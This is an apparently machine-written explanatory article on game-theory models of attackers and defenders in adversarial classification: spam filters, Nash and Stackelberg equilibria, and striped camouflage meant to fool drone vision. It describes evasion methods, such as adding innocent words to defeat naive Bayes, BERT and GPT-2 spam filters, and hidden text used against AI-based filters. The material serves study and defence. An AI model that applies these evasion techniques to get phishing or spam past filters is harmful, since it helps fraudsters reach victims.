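# Game-theoretic models of attackers and defenders who adapt to each other in adversarial classification

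## Players, payoffs and order of moves

Adversarial classification is the study of automatic classifiers that face an opponent who alters their inputs to make them give wrong answers. A classifier is a rule that assigns things to categories by their measured features. A spam filter assigns an email to "spam" or "legitimate" by its words, and the recognition software on a military drone assigns a patch of a camera image to "truck" or "background" by its shapes and edges. The defender chooses the rule, and the attacker alters the emails or the trucks. Each player's best move depends on what the other does, so the contest is a subject for game theory, the mathematical study of such decisions. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) gave an early formal model in *Adversarial Classification*, in which a spam filter plays against a spammer whose payoff falls with each change to a message. Researchers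 have since asked whether the players in such a contest eventually stop changing their strategies, and how much the defender loses in the meantime.

Most classifiers learn their rule from examples. The defender collects inputs that people have already labeled correctly, and a training procedure adjusts the rule until it reproduces those labels well. The trained classifier usually gives each input a score and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. It can flag a harmless input (a false alarm) or pass a hostile one (a miss), and lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms. In symbols, an input is a list of features x = (x₁, …, xₙ) and the classifier is a function C(x). The attacker replaces a hostile x with an altered version A(x), chosen so that C(A(x)) is "harmless". The defender's difficulty is that C was trained on inputs like x but now receives A(x).

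In an evasion attack, the attacker alters an input after the classifier has been trained. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, cite stop signs that vision systems misclassified as speed-limit signs. An attacker can instead corrupt the training data so that the classifier learns a wrong rule. Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, treat this as a separate family of attacks. In their general scheme, the defender first chooses a training procedure. The attacker, who may know that choice, then chooses how to tamper with the training data, the later inputs (as in pure evasion) or both. Training then produces a classifier, and its errors on the later inputs determine how well each side does.

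Military camouflage is an old form of evasion that now has to defeat software as well as the human eye. In the days before June 1, 2026, pictures appeared of Russian Ural and KAMAZ trucks painted with white zebra stripes or leaf-like swirls. Newdick (2026), in *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones*, interpreted the paint as a measure against Ukrainian drones that recognize vehicles by machine vision. In the University of Texas Radionavigation Lab's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026), Todd Humphreys explains that the paint pushes a truck "out of distribution", meaning that it no longer resembles the training images. Humphreys expects any one pattern to work only briefly, because the defender can retrain on thousands of pictures of striped trucks. The attacker can then change the paint "and the cycle starts again".

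It is unclear how well the stripes work. Major Mykola Kolesnyk, who commands a Ukrainian drone regiment, said in UNITED24 Media's *Russia’s “Zebra” Vehicles Are Still Easy Prey for Ukrainian Drones, Commander Says* that Ukrainian munitions would hit the trucks regardless of their paint. That may be true even if the paint defeats the software, because remote human operators still fly battlefield drones, as the Radionavigation Lab's *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026) notes. A striped truck is more conspicuous to a person than a green one. Newdick adds that developers could train a drone to hunt for the stripes, since nothing else on the battlefield has them, and that infrared sensors may be unaffected. RUSI's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026), an expert comment on the British defence institute's website, also says the outcome depends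 on how the defender combines optical and thermal cameras and on whether the paint reduces the truck's heat signature.

Decoys instead provoke false alarms. In *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, Maurin (2026) describes unarmed Russian drones made of foam or wood, with a lens that gives them nearly the radar signature of an armed Shahed. Each costs less than $10,000, while a Western interceptor missile costs at least several hundred thousand. Maurin, whose company develops decoys, argues that deception should now target the whole automated chain of sensing and classification, but presents the effect on classifiers as a proposal, not something observed in battle.

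### Evasion and drift

Engineers have long had methods for dealing with classifiers that go out of date as data change. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) divides these changes by source. Exogenous change has causes outside the classifier. For example, a population ages, and a hospital's patients no longer resemble those in its records. Endogenous change results from using the classifier, as when a system that ranks patients by urgency alters who comes to the hospital.

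*Performative Prediction* (2020) formalized endogenous change, in which the deployed model affects the data it encounters. Let θ be the model's settings and D(θ) the distribution of data that arises once the model is in use. Under endogenous change, a new θ produces a new D(θ), whereas exogenous drift would be the same under any θ. The usual remedy is to retrain on recent data. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) explains that this may not solve the problem because the retrained model shifts the distribution again, and a model that no longer fits the data remains in use until the next round. The defender would like a model that is optimal for the data distribution it produces.

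A prediction can change what it predicts even when nobody wants it to be wrong, as when traffic forecasts alter traffic. Evasion is the special case in which someone makes the change to defeat the classifier. Dalvi and colleagues pointed out that learning methods designed for drift let the data change over time, but not as a function of the classifier. Spammers had already been adapting to classifiers. Simple statistical filters worked well until spammers began to add innocent words and break up telltale ones with punctuation. Once filters could detect those tricks, spammers found others. Spammers gain most by changing the features that best separate spam from legitimate mail.

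### The two-sensor game

A small invented example makes these ideas exact. A defender wants to detect a vehicle and can run only one detector at a time, visual or thermal. The attacker has time for only one disguise, camouflage paint or a screen that hides heat. The probability of detection depends on both choices:

| | Attacker uses paint | Attacker uses heat screen |
|---|---|---|
| **Defender uses visual detector** | 0.2 | 0.9 |
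| **Defender uses thermal detector** | 0.8 | 0.4 |

The defender wants only to maximize this number, and the attacker wants only to minimize it. The game is zero-sum because any gain for one player is an equal loss for the other.

Suppose first that the attacker does not adapt. Half the vehicles carry paint and half carry screens because that is what the depots stock. The visual detector then finds (0.2 + 0.9)/2 = 0.55 of them and the thermal detector finds (0.8 + 0.4)/2 = 0.6. The defender therefore installs the thermal detector, which remains the better choice as long as more than 5/11 of the vehicles carry paint. Now suppose the attacker finds out which detector is in use and puts a heat screen on every vehicle. Detection falls from 0.6 to 0.4 solely because the attacker has changed its choice of disguise.

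A player's best response is the move that serves that player best given the other player's move. The attacker's best response to the thermal detector is the heat screen. From there, the best responses form a cycle. The defender switches to the visual detector (0.4 rises to 0.9), the attacker switches to paint (0.9 falls to 0.2), the defender returns to thermal (0.2 rises to 0.8), and the attacker returns to the screen (0.8 falls to 0.4). A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing alone. No cell of the table is one, because in each cell one player would gain by switching. Humphreys's cycle of repainting and retraining has the same form.

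Suppose next that the defender has to choose openly and cannot change afterwards, for instance because the detector is visible on the airframe. This is a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits first and a follower sees the commitment and responds. The Stackelberg equilibrium is the outcome when the leader takes that response into account. The attacker will respond to the visual detector by painting, which gives detection of 0.2, and to the thermal detector by using the screen, which gives 0.4. The defender therefore chooses the thermal detector. Comparing worst cases and choosing the least bad is called the minimax rule (strictly, maximin for the player who wants the number high).

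So far both players have used pure strategies, single fixed moves. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over moves. Let the defender use the visual detector with probability p and the thermal one otherwise, drawing afresh for each flight so that the attacker cannot tell which is coming. The chance of detection is then

- against paint: 0.2p + 0.8(1 − p) = 0.8 − 0.6p
- against a heat screen: 0.9p + 0.4(1 − p) = 0.4 + 0.5p

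As p rises, the detection rate falls for painted vehicles (0.8 − 0.6p) and rises for screened ones (0.4 + 0.5p). The attacker will pick the disguise with the lower rate, so the defender does best by making the two rates equal. This happens at p = 4/11, where detection is 32/55, or about 0.582, whatever the attacker does. Any other p lets the attacker push detection lower. At p = 1/2, for example, the attacker would paint every vehicle and hold detection to 0.5.

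The attacker can make the same calculation. Painting with probability 5/11 and using the screen otherwise keeps the probability of detection to 32/55 against either detector. Since the defender can guarantee at least this probability, neither side can do better against a competent opponent, and 32/55 is the value of the game. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every zero-sum game between two players with finitely many moves has such a value if the players may use mixed strategies. This result is called the minimax theorem. The two strategies that guarantee the value form a Nash equilibrium, which in this game exists only in mixed strategies because the best responses in pure strategies go in a circle.

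The defender does not have to hide the 4/11 probability of flying the visual detector. *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016) explains that in a zero-sum game the best mix to announce in advance is also the best mix to play in secret. An attacker who knows the probability still cannot push detection below 0.582. The defender does have to hide the result of each draw. If it leaks, the attacker paints against the visual detector and uses the screen against the thermal one, and detection drops to (4/11 × 0.2) + (7/11 × 0.4), or about 0.327. Always flying the thermal detector, even openly, gives 0.4, so a defender who cannot keep the draw secret should not randomize.

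In the remaining case, the attacker moves first, and the defender sees the disguise before choosing a detector. The defender then uses the thermal detector against paint, for a payoff of 0.8, and the visual detector against a screen, for a payoff of 0.9. The attacker foresees this and chooses paint, so the defender gets 0.8, provided the defender switches detectors before the attacker can change disguise again.

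Out of 1,000 vehicles, the same two detectors find 400 when the defender commits openly to one of them, about 582 when the defender randomizes between them and keeps each draw secret, and 800 when the defender moves last. Secret randomization therefore finds about 182 more vehicles than open commitment, but a defender who randomizes finds about 255 fewer if the draws leak. Moving last finds about 218 more than the best random mix. These differences arise without any improvement in the sensors, and accuracy measured on a fixed set of test images cannot show them because the disguises in those images do not respond to the detector.

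### When commitment helps

Moving first and in the open hurts the defender in the two-sensor game because the players' aims are exactly opposed. In other games it can help. Conitzer gives an example with two moves for each side, in which the first number is the leader's payoff and the second the follower's:

| | Follower plays left | Follower plays right |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader plays up** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
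| **Leader plays down** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

If both players move at the same time, "up" is better for the leader whatever the follower does. The follower knows this and plays "left", so each gets 1. But if the leader can make a binding commitment to play "down", the follower's best response is "right" and the leader gets 2. Committing to play "down" just over half the time raises the leader's average payoff to nearly 2.5, because the follower still prefers "right". A non-binding promise would not work, because once the follower had played "right", the leader would gain by switching to "up".

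Most real contests over classifiers are not exactly zero-sum. The resources a spammer uses to disguise a message are a loss to the spammer but not a gain to the defender, and a false alarm may harm the defender without helping the attacker. The order of moves can then help or hurt the defender, depending on the payoffs. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) identifies a class of games between a defender and an attacker in which the defender should play the same mixed strategy whether it commits first or moves at the same time as the attacker.

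## The first model: a spam filter against an adversary with costs

In the spam experiments of Dalvi and colleagues, the payoffs per message were:

| Outcome | Spammer | Defender |
|---|---|---|
| Filter flags spam | 0 | 1 |
| Filter passes spam | 20 | −1 |
| Filter flags legitimate mail | 0 | −10, −100 or −1,000 |
| Filter passes legitimate mail | 0 | 1 |

The false-alarm penalty varied from run to run, but it was always the largest number in the defender's column because losing a legitimate email is usually much worse than seeing an unwanted one.

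The spammer also incurs a cost for every change to a message. Changing the features x into x′ costs W(x, x′), the sum of the costs of the individual changes. The spammer looks for the lowest-cost change that gets the message past the filter and makes it only if it costs less than the gain from getting through, which is 20 here. Otherwise the spammer sends the message unaltered. The costs reflect a real constraint, since a spammer who edits an advertisement too heavily will no longer sell anything with it.

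Dalvi and colleagues tried three versions of these costs. In the first, the spammer can only add words, at a cost of 1 each. In the second, added words cost 0.1 per character. In the third, the spammer replaces words with synonyms from the WordNet dictionary, at a cost of 1 each. The budget allows about 20 added words, 200 added characters or 20 synonyms. The general model also includes a cost to the defender for measuring each feature, but this cost is almost zero for reading a word, so the spam experiments did not test its effect.

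### The cheapest disguise

The defender starts with a naive Bayes filter, which was the standard method for spam at the time. It learns from labeled emails how often each word occurs in spam and in legitimate mail. It then treats the words of a new message as independent pieces of evidence (a "naive" assumption, since words in real text are related) and adds them up:

log [P(spam | x) / P(legitimate | x)] = log [P(spam) / P(legitimate)] + Σᵢ log [P(xᵢ | spam) / P(xᵢ | legitimate)]

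Each term in the sum is the log-odds of one word. It is positive if the word's presence or absence points to spam and negative if it points to legitimate mail. The defender flags a message when flagging has the higher expected payoff. With a false-alarm penalty of 10, the odds of spam must exceed (1 + 10)/(1 + 1) = 5.5, a probability of about 85%. With a penalty of 1,000, they must exceed 500.5.

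Suppose, as an invented example, that half of all mail is spam, the penalty is 10 and the filter looks at only three words:

| Word | Share of spam containing it | Share of legitimate mail containing it | Log-odds if present | Log-odds if absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mortgage | 50% | 1% | 3.91 | −0.68 |
| workshop | 10% | 50% | −1.61 | 0.59 |
| grammar | 10% | 40% | −1.39 | 0.41 |

A message with "mortgage" and neither of the other words scores 3.91 + 0.59 + 0.41 = 4.91. The threshold is the natural logarithm of 5.5, about 1.70, so the filter flags the message, and the spammer must lower the score by about 3.2 to get it through. Dropping "mortgage" would spoil the advertisement, but the spammer can add the other two words. Adding "workshop" changes its term from 0.59 to −1.61, which lowers the score by 2.20. Adding "grammar" lowers it by 1.79. Neither word is enough alone, but together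 they bring the score down to 0.92, and the message passes. At 1 per word, the additions cost the spammer 2, far less than the 20 they earn.

With thousands of words available, the spammer faces a form of the knapsack problem, the puzzle of choosing items by weight and value. Let Δᵢ be the amount by which change i lowers the score, Wᵢ its cost, and δᵢ equal 1 if the spammer makes the change and 0 if not. The spammer must minimize Σ Wᵢδᵢ while keeping Σ Δᵢδᵢ at least as large as the gap. If all words cost the same, the spammer adds the most effective ones first. If cost depends on length, the spammer must weigh one long, effective word against several short, weaker ones, and no known method solves every such problem exactly in reasonable time.

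Dalvi and colleagues got around this by rounding the log-odds to whole numbers and building the answer up from smaller problems. If F(i, w) is the least cost of closing a gap of w with the first i words, then

F(i, w) = min { F(i − 1, w), Wᵢ + F(i − 1, w − Δᵢ) }

The first option leaves word i out and the second adds it. F is zero once no gap remains, and infinite if a gap remains but there are no words left to consider. Finer rounding makes the answer as exact as desired. Finding a disguise took about half a second per email when cost depended on length, and less than five milliseconds in the other two versions.

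### The defender's reply

The defender now works out how the spammer will alter each message and recalculates the odds. Legitimate senders do not disguise their mail, so only the probabilities for spam change. If A(x) is what the spammer sends in place of x, the chance that a spam message arrives as x′ is the total probability of all the originals that end up as x′:

P_A(x′ | spam) = Σ P(x | spam), over all x with A(x) = x′

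Before any disguise, a message containing all three words has a probability of 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.005 among spam and 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.002 among legitimate messages, so the odds of spam are only 2.5. But the spammer now turns three other kinds of message into this one: "mortgage" alone (probability 0.405), "mortgage" with "workshop" (0.045) and "mortgage" with "grammar" (0.045). This raises its probability among spam to 0.5 and the odds to 250, so the defender flags it. The odds for "mortgage" alone were 135, so the disguise has made that message more suspicious.

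The defender can also use this reasoning to let through some legitimate mail. A spammer would have made sure that every "mortgage" message contained both of the other words, so a "mortgage" message that lacks either of them must be legitimate. Out of 1,000 spam messages, the original filter misses 505 before the attack and all 1,000 after it, while the new filter misses 500. False alarms fall from 8 to 2 per 1,000 legitimate messages. However, if the spammer stopped adding words, nearly all the "mortgage" messages would get through the new filter.

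A filter with a realistic vocabulary cannot list every possible original. Dalvi and colleagues proved that if x′ is the cheapest disguise for some original, it is also the cheapest disguise for any version of that original with some of the changes already made. The defender can therefore undo one change at a time and add up the probabilities of only the originals this finds. The sum is a lower bound on the total probability, and they found that classifying by it worked well in practice. In the three-word example, the bound leaves out the original that contains only "mortgage" and gives 0.095 instead of 0.5, but the odds are still 47.5, well above the threshold.

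### The Ling-Spam experiment

Dalvi and colleagues tested the method on Ling-Spam, a collection of 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages sent to it. They divided the collection into ten parts and tested each part on a filter trained on the other nine. With a false-alarm penalty of 10, the errors were:

| Spammer's method | Misses, plain filter | Misses, adversary-aware filter | False alarms, plain filter | False alarms, adversary-aware filter |
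|---|---|---|---|---|
| No changes | 94 | not reported | 2 | not reported |
| Adding words, cost per word | 481 | 93 | 2 | 0 |
| Adding words, cost per character | 477 | 94 | 2 | 0 |
| Substituting synonyms | 408 | 164 | 2 | 1 |

Adding words completely defeated the plain filter, cutting the defender's average payoff per message from 0.93 to 0.66. The adversary-aware filter raised it to 0.94, so, as in the three-word example, it did slightly better against disguised spam than the plain filter had done against undisguised spam. Synonyms fooled the plain filter less often, but the defender recovered less of the loss. Raising the penalty to 1,000 made both filters more cautious, but the pattern was the same. The plain filter missed 165 undisguised messages and all 481 disguised ones, while the adversary-aware filter missed 164 disguised ones.

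These figures show how much the defender gains from correctly forecasting the attack. The simulated spammer made exactly the changes the defender had planned for, at costs the defender knew, and had no chance to respond to the new filter. In each trial the defender in effect moved last, which was also the best position in the two-sensor game.

The attack was realistic, since spammers were already adding innocent words to their messages. Even one word can greatly weaken a filter. In *Adversarial Machine Learning: Bayesian Perspectives*, by Ríos Insua, Naveiro and colleagues (2020), a simulated spammer added a single well-chosen word to each message in another collection, and the share of spam that a naive Bayes filter missed rose from 19% to 50%.

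The same trick works on filters newer than naive Bayes. Tang and Li (2025), in *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection*, tested it on Ling-Spam against filters based on the language models BERT and GPT-2. They chose 23 words, including "workshop", "grammar" and "linguistic", by attacking a different, simpler classifier. Without the added words, the fully trained BERT and GPT-2 filters missed about 2% and 3% of spam. They missed all of it when the words came at the start of each message, and 4% and 10% when the words came at the end. The filters may have missed all the spam in the first case because they read only the first 32 tokens (words or pieces of words) of a message, so 23 added words leave little or no room for the spam itself. In July 2026 the email security company Barracuda reported more than a million phishing attacks since April that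 used hidden text to mislead filters, including AI-based ones. According to Barracuda's *Technique developed to evade traditional spam filters* (2026), generative AI has made such text easy to produce and vary. Hiding the text from the reader also removes much of the cost that restrains the spammer in the 2004 model.

### The repeated game

Dalvi and colleagues also ran the game for many rounds, in the version where each added word costs 1. At the end of each round, the spammer trained a naive Bayes filter on the decisions of the defender's current filter and used this copy to find the lowest-cost disguises for the next round. The defender anticipated those disguises and replied as before. The adversary-aware filter did better than plain naive Bayes in every round, but the players never reached an equilibrium, and the defender's average payoff alternated between two values.

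This happened because the "good" words, those that make a message look legitimate, changed in value. Suppose "workshop" is one of the best words to add in the first round. It then appears in a great deal of spam, and a filter trained on that mail no longer counts it as a sign of legitimacy. In the second round the spammer drops it and adds other words. "Workshop" becomes rare in spam again, so the next filter restores its value, and the spammer goes back to it in the third round. By then the words from the second round have lost their value, and the spammer keeps alternating between the two groups.

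The three-word example has a similar cycle. Once the defender flags messages with all three words and passes the rest, the spammer's best response is to stop adding words. The defender's best response to undisguised spam is the original filter, and the spammer then starts adding words again. The experiment's regular two-step cycle probably arose partly because each side learned only from the latest round. A filter trained on mail from several rounds, including some in which spammers used "workshop" and some in which they didn't, might have given the word a steadier value.

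A defender can also stop this cycle by ignoring good words. *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (2018) proposes filters in which no feature can lower the spam score, so adding words never helps the spammer. But the defender can then no longer use "workshop" as evidence that a message is legitimate. The spammer can still remove or replace suspicious words, but has to put more effort into writing new spam.

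### Open questions

The repeated game does not rule out an equilibrium. The two-sensor game has one in mixed strategies even though its best responses cycle, and Dalvi and colleagues tested only fixed filters and fixed disguises. They proved that an equilibrium always exists in one special case, where the spammer can turn one given message into another either at a cost of 1 or not at all. Finding it takes time polynomial in the number of possible messages, but that number doubles with each word added to the vocabulary. The players would also have to know the exact probability of every message.

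Dalvi and colleagues left open when equilibria exist in the general case, what form they take and whether repeated play converges to them. Searching for an equilibrium directly is infeasible for any realistic vocabulary. A vocabulary of three words allows 2³ = 8 different messages and 2⁸ = 256 different filters, since a filter may flag or pass each message. Ten words allow 1,024 messages and 2¹⁰²⁴ filters, a number with 309 digits. Dalvi and colleagues also doubted that an equilibrium would be much use in practice, because it assumes an opponent who plays optimally, and real spammers often do not.

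They settled instead for players who look one step ahead. The spammer chooses an attack on the plain filter, assuming the defender won't change it, and the defender then adjusts the filter to that attack, assuming the spammer won't respond. Li and Vorobeychik (*Evasion-Robust Classification on Binary Domains*, 2018) describe this as the first two steps of a sequence of best responses. Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, 2016) object that each player can adapt only once, and they compute equilibria instead. Kantarcıoğlu, Xi and Clifton (*Classifier evaluation and attribute selection against active adversaries*, 2010) also look for an equilibrium because, they argue, a defender should know how well a filter will perform in the long run before paying to deploy it.

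The other strong assumption is that each side knows everything about the other. The spammer knows every probability in the filter, and the defender knows what every change costs the spammer. Dalvi and colleagues thought that real players could at least make rough guesses, and left the effect of wrong guesses to future work. In one later model, the attacker learns about the filter by sending it test messages. *Adversarial classification: An adversarial risk analysis approach* (Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues, 2018) simulated a spammer whose beliefs about the filter differed from those the defender had assumed. The larger the difference, the less accurate the game-theoretic filter became, while a filter that allowed for a range of possible beliefs lost less accuracy.

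## Simultaneous moves: Nash equilibrium when aims are only partly opposed

A fraudster who emails people to steal their card details wants money. An email provider wants to stop such messages without blocking legitimate ones. These aims are only partly opposed, because false alarms hurt only the provider and the burden of disguising messages falls only on the fraudster. Spam also brings in far less money than it costs others. Rao and Reiley (2012), in *The Economics of Spam*, estimated that it cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million worldwide.

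A defender who treats such a game as zero-sum prepares for an attacker who wants to cause as much damage as possible, even if that reduces the attacker's profit. The resulting minimax filter guards against attacks that no profit-seeking attacker would make, and may do worse against the attacks that actually occur. The defender can instead give each player a separate payoff and look for a Nash equilibrium.

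### The Nash prediction game

Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer (2012), in *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems*, let both players move without seeing the other's choice. The defender chooses the weights w of a filter that flags a message with features x when its score, w·x, is positive. The other player represents all senders, honest and dishonest, and changes the training messages x₁, …, xₙ into x₁′, …, xₙ′. The label yᵢ is +1 for spam and −1 for legitimate mail. Each player minimizes a cost:

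- defender: Σᵢ c_D,i ℓ_D(w·xᵢ′, yᵢ) + ρ_D Ω_D(w)
- attacker: Σᵢ c_A,i ℓ_A(w·xᵢ′, yᵢ) + ρ_A Ω_A(x, x′)

The loss ℓ measures how bad a message's score is for the player, and the factors c make some messages count more than others. Ω_D is a regularizer, a penalty on large weights that keeps the filter from relying on chance patterns in the training sample. Ω_A is the attacker's regularizer, a penalty for altering messages. The constants ρ_D and ρ_A set the strength of the two penalties, so a large ρ_A describes an attacker who loses a lot by altering messages.

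One version of the game is Nash logistic regression. With all messages equally important, its costs are:

- defender: (1/n) Σᵢ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ w·xᵢ′)) + (ρ_D/2)‖w‖²
- attacker: (1/n) Σᵢ log(1 + exp(w·xᵢ′)) + (ρ_A/2n) Σᵢ ‖xᵢ′ − xᵢ‖²

The defender's loss is that of ordinary logistic regression, a standard way to train a classifier, but computed on the altered messages. The attacker's loss rises with the score whatever the label, since no sender wants to be blocked. On legitimate mail the two losses are therefore identical, and both players want a low score. On spam the defender wants a high score and the attacker a low one, but the game is not zero-sum because the total of their losses changes with the score. At a score of 3 the defender loses 0.05 and the attacker 3.05, while at a score of 0 each loses 0.69.

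The model allows honest senders to change their mail, but they hardly do so in equilibrium. On data from an email provider, Brückner and colleagues found an average of 0.7 words added and 1.0 removed per legitimate message, compared with 22.5 added and 31.2 removed per spam message.

The two-sensor game has no equilibrium in pure strategies, but a Nash prediction game has at least one if it meets these conditions:

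- Both loss functions are convex (they never curve downward) and twice continuously differentiable.
- Both regularizers are strongly convex, meaning that they curve upward by at least some fixed amount everywhere, and are equally smooth.
- Each player's set of possible moves is non-empty, compact (closed and bounded) and convex (it includes every point between any two of its members).

Each player then has exactly one best response to any move, and this response changes gradually as the other player's move changes. A fixed-point theorem guarantees that at least one pair of moves are best responses to each other. The two-sensor game, by contrast, has no pure strategy halfway between paint and a heat screen, and best responses jump from one to the other.

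The conditions also exclude the most natural loss function, a count of errors, because it jumps when a score crosses zero. The logistic loss is a smooth approximation to that count. The equilibrium therefore holds for a smoothed version of the game, and a spammer who cares only whether a message gets through may still have a reason to deviate.

### One equilibrium or several

A game can have more than one equilibrium. Two drivers who meet on a narrow road are safe if both keep left or both keep right, but they crash if one keeps left and the other keeps right. Similarly, a filter from one equilibrium may do very badly against an attack from another. *Nash Equilibria of Static Prediction Games* (Brückner and Scheffer, 2009) warns that such a mismatch can leave the defender worse off than preparing for the worst case would. Playing an equilibrium strategy is therefore safe only if the game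 has just one equilibrium.

To see when this is so, let u = (w, x′) be a pair of moves, and let g(u) list the slopes of each player's cost with respect to that player's own move. At an equilibrium away from the edges of the allowed sets, every slope is zero. Now suppose that for any two different pairs u and v,

(g(u) − g(v)) · (u − v) > 0

Two equilibria would both have g = 0, which would make the left side zero, so there can be only one. (A similar argument covers equilibria at the edges.)

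The regularizers help to satisfy this inequality, while the effect of each player's move on the other's slopes can work against it. Brückner and colleagues proved that, for losses with equal curvature, the equilibrium is unique if

ρ_D λ_D × ρ_A λ_A > τ² Σᵢ c_D,i c_A,i

together with a technical condition on the cost factors. Here λ_D and λ_A are the smallest curvatures of the two regularizers, and τ is the largest possible size of half the sum of the two losses' slopes. In unweighted Nash logistic regression, λ_D = 1, λ_A = 1/n, τ is below 1, and the sum on the right is n × (1/n)² = 1/n. The factors of 1/n cancel, so it is enough that

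ρ_D ρ_A ≥ 1

If the attacker faces only a small penalty for making changes, say ρ_A = 1/4, the defender needs ρ_D to be at least 4. This keeps the weights small, so that no single word has much effect on the classification.

The term τ also indicates where extra equilibria could come from. If the players' losses were exact opposites, their slopes would cancel and τ would be zero. In Nash logistic regression, the largest values of τ come from legitimate mail, where both players want the same thing, as the two drivers do.

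The 2009 paper had claimed uniqueness without requiring a minimum strength for the regularizers, but Kanzow found a flaw in the proof. The proof wrote a matrix as the sum of two others and showed that all the eigenvalues of each had positive real parts, which does not guarantee the same for the sum. (Eigenvalues are the factors by which a matrix stretches certain directions.) For example, the matrix with rows (1, 10) and (0, 1) and the matrix with rows (1, 0) and (10, 1) each have 1 as their only eigenvalue, but their sum, with rows (2, 10) and (10, 2), has eigenvalues 12 and −8. The corrected theorem added the condition on ρ_D and ρ_A.

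That condition is sufficient but apparently stricter than necessary. Brückner and colleagues ran two different solution methods from random starting points on samples of 400 emails. The methods always reached the same equilibrium when the product ρ_D ρ_A was at least 1, and also when it was below 1 by a factor of up to 4. At larger factors, some runs failed to converge or moved toward different equilibria. The paper's text gives these larger factors as 8 and 16, but its graph labels correspond to 16 and 64.

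### Tests on email

Brückner and colleagues then compared ordinary and Nash logistic regression on four email collections, with and without the equilibrium attack. They trained each filter on 200 spam and 200 legitimate messages and repeated the test 100 times. The scores are F-measures, which combine the share of flagged messages that are spam with the share of spam that is flagged, and equal 1 for a perfect filter.

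| Email collection | Ordinary, no attack | Nash, no attack | Ordinary, attack | Nash, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email provider | 0.957 | 0.924 | 0.912 | 0.925 |
| Mailing lists | 0.987 | 0.984 | 0.958 | 0.976 |
| Private mail | 0.961 | 0.944 | 0.903 | 0.912 |
| TREC 2007 | 0.980 | 0.979 | 0.955 | 0.961 |

The Nash filter did better under attack in every collection. On the provider's data, however, it scored 0.033 less than the ordinary filter when there was no attack and only 0.013 more when there was one. By average score, it would be worth using there only if the attack were present more than about 72% of the time. On the mailing lists the threshold is about 14%. The simulated attacker also played exactly the strategy that the Nash filter was designed to counter, an advantage shared by the adversary-aware filter of Dalvi and colleagues.

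In a second test, the researchers used real changes in the mail, training the filters on older messages and testing them on later ones. They divided each collection's test mail into 20 consecutive periods, which gave 80 comparisons. Nash logistic regression was significantly better than ordinary logistic regression in 59 of these and significantly worse in 5. It also beat a worst-case filter, Invar-SVM, by 57 to 5. Some of its advantage over Invar-SVM may come from a more realistic range of attacks rather than from being less pessimistic, because Invar-SVM was designed only for the removal of words (up to 25 per message), whereas the Nash attacker could also add them.

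The second test also does not establish that spammers were playing the equilibrium, because mail changes for many reasons and a filter with small weights may cope better with all of them. The Nash filters had little advantage on the TREC 2007 collection, probably because it spans only a few months and the mail had hardly changed. Their advantage also shrank as the training set grew, and they took up to 150 times as long to train as the ordinary filters.

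### Randomizing over thresholds

In the Nash prediction game, the defender chooses one fixed filter. Rota Bulò, Biggio and colleagues (2016), in *Randomized Prediction Games for Adversarial Machine Learning*, extended the game so that both players draw their moves from probability distributions. They kept a standard classifier, the support vector machine, and gave up the guarantee of a unique equilibrium because they thought that changing the classifier to restore it might worsen performance.

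Dritsoula and colleagues start without restricting the classifier. In their game, the defender observes a pattern of behavior, such as how many times someone accesses a server, and decides whether to flag it. The person is an attacker with probability p and otherwise a normal user, who chooses pattern i with a known probability Pᵢ. An attacker who chooses pattern i receives a reward rᵢ and loses d if the defender flags it. The defender loses whatever the attacker gains, plus f for each false alarm, so the game is not zero-sum.

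With m patterns there are 2^m possible classifiers, but the defender needs only the m + 1 threshold rules, which flag every pattern whose reward to an attacker is at least t. These are enough because, in equilibrium, a more rewarding pattern is at least as likely to raise an alarm as a less rewarding one. Otherwise, attackers would abandon the less rewarding pattern, and the defender would have no reason to flag it. A random choice among thresholds can produce any set of alarm probabilities that never falls as the reward rises.

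Let πᵢ be the probability that the defender flags pattern i, and αᵢ the probability that an attacker chooses it. An attacker who uses both i and j must find them equally profitable, or the attacker would drop the worse one. This is the attacker's indifference condition:

rᵢ − dπᵢ = rⱼ − dπⱼ, so πⱼ − πᵢ = (rⱼ − rᵢ)/d

The defender, in turn, will flag a pattern only some of the time if flagging it gains exactly as much as it costs. For each attacker there are (1 − p)/p normal users, so the defender's condition is

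dαᵢ = f × [(1 − p)/p] × Pᵢ, so αᵢ = [(1 − p)/p] × (f/d) × Pᵢ

Each side's strategy must therefore leave the other indifferent. The attacker imitates normal traffic by using each of these patterns in proportion to its frequency among normal users. If the attacker used one pattern more often than that, the defender would gain by always flagging that pattern.

### A worked example

Suppose that there are three patterns with rewards of 1, 2 and 3, that detection costs the attacker 4 and that a false alarm costs the defender 10. Half of the people are attackers, so (1 − p)/p = 1. The equilibrium is:

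| Pattern | Attacker's reward | Share of normal traffic | Share of attacks | Probability of an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The calculation starts with pattern 3, the most rewarding one. The defender's condition gives α₃ = (10/4) × 0.2 = 0.5, a share that would rise with the defender's loss from a false alarm. For pattern 2 the same formula gives (10/4) × 0.3 = 0.75, but only half of the attacks remain. Even if all of these used pattern 2, flagging it would gain the defender 4 × 0.5 = 2 and lose 10 × 0.3 = 3, so the defender never flags it. The attacker's condition then gives π₃ = (3 − 2)/4 = 0.25.

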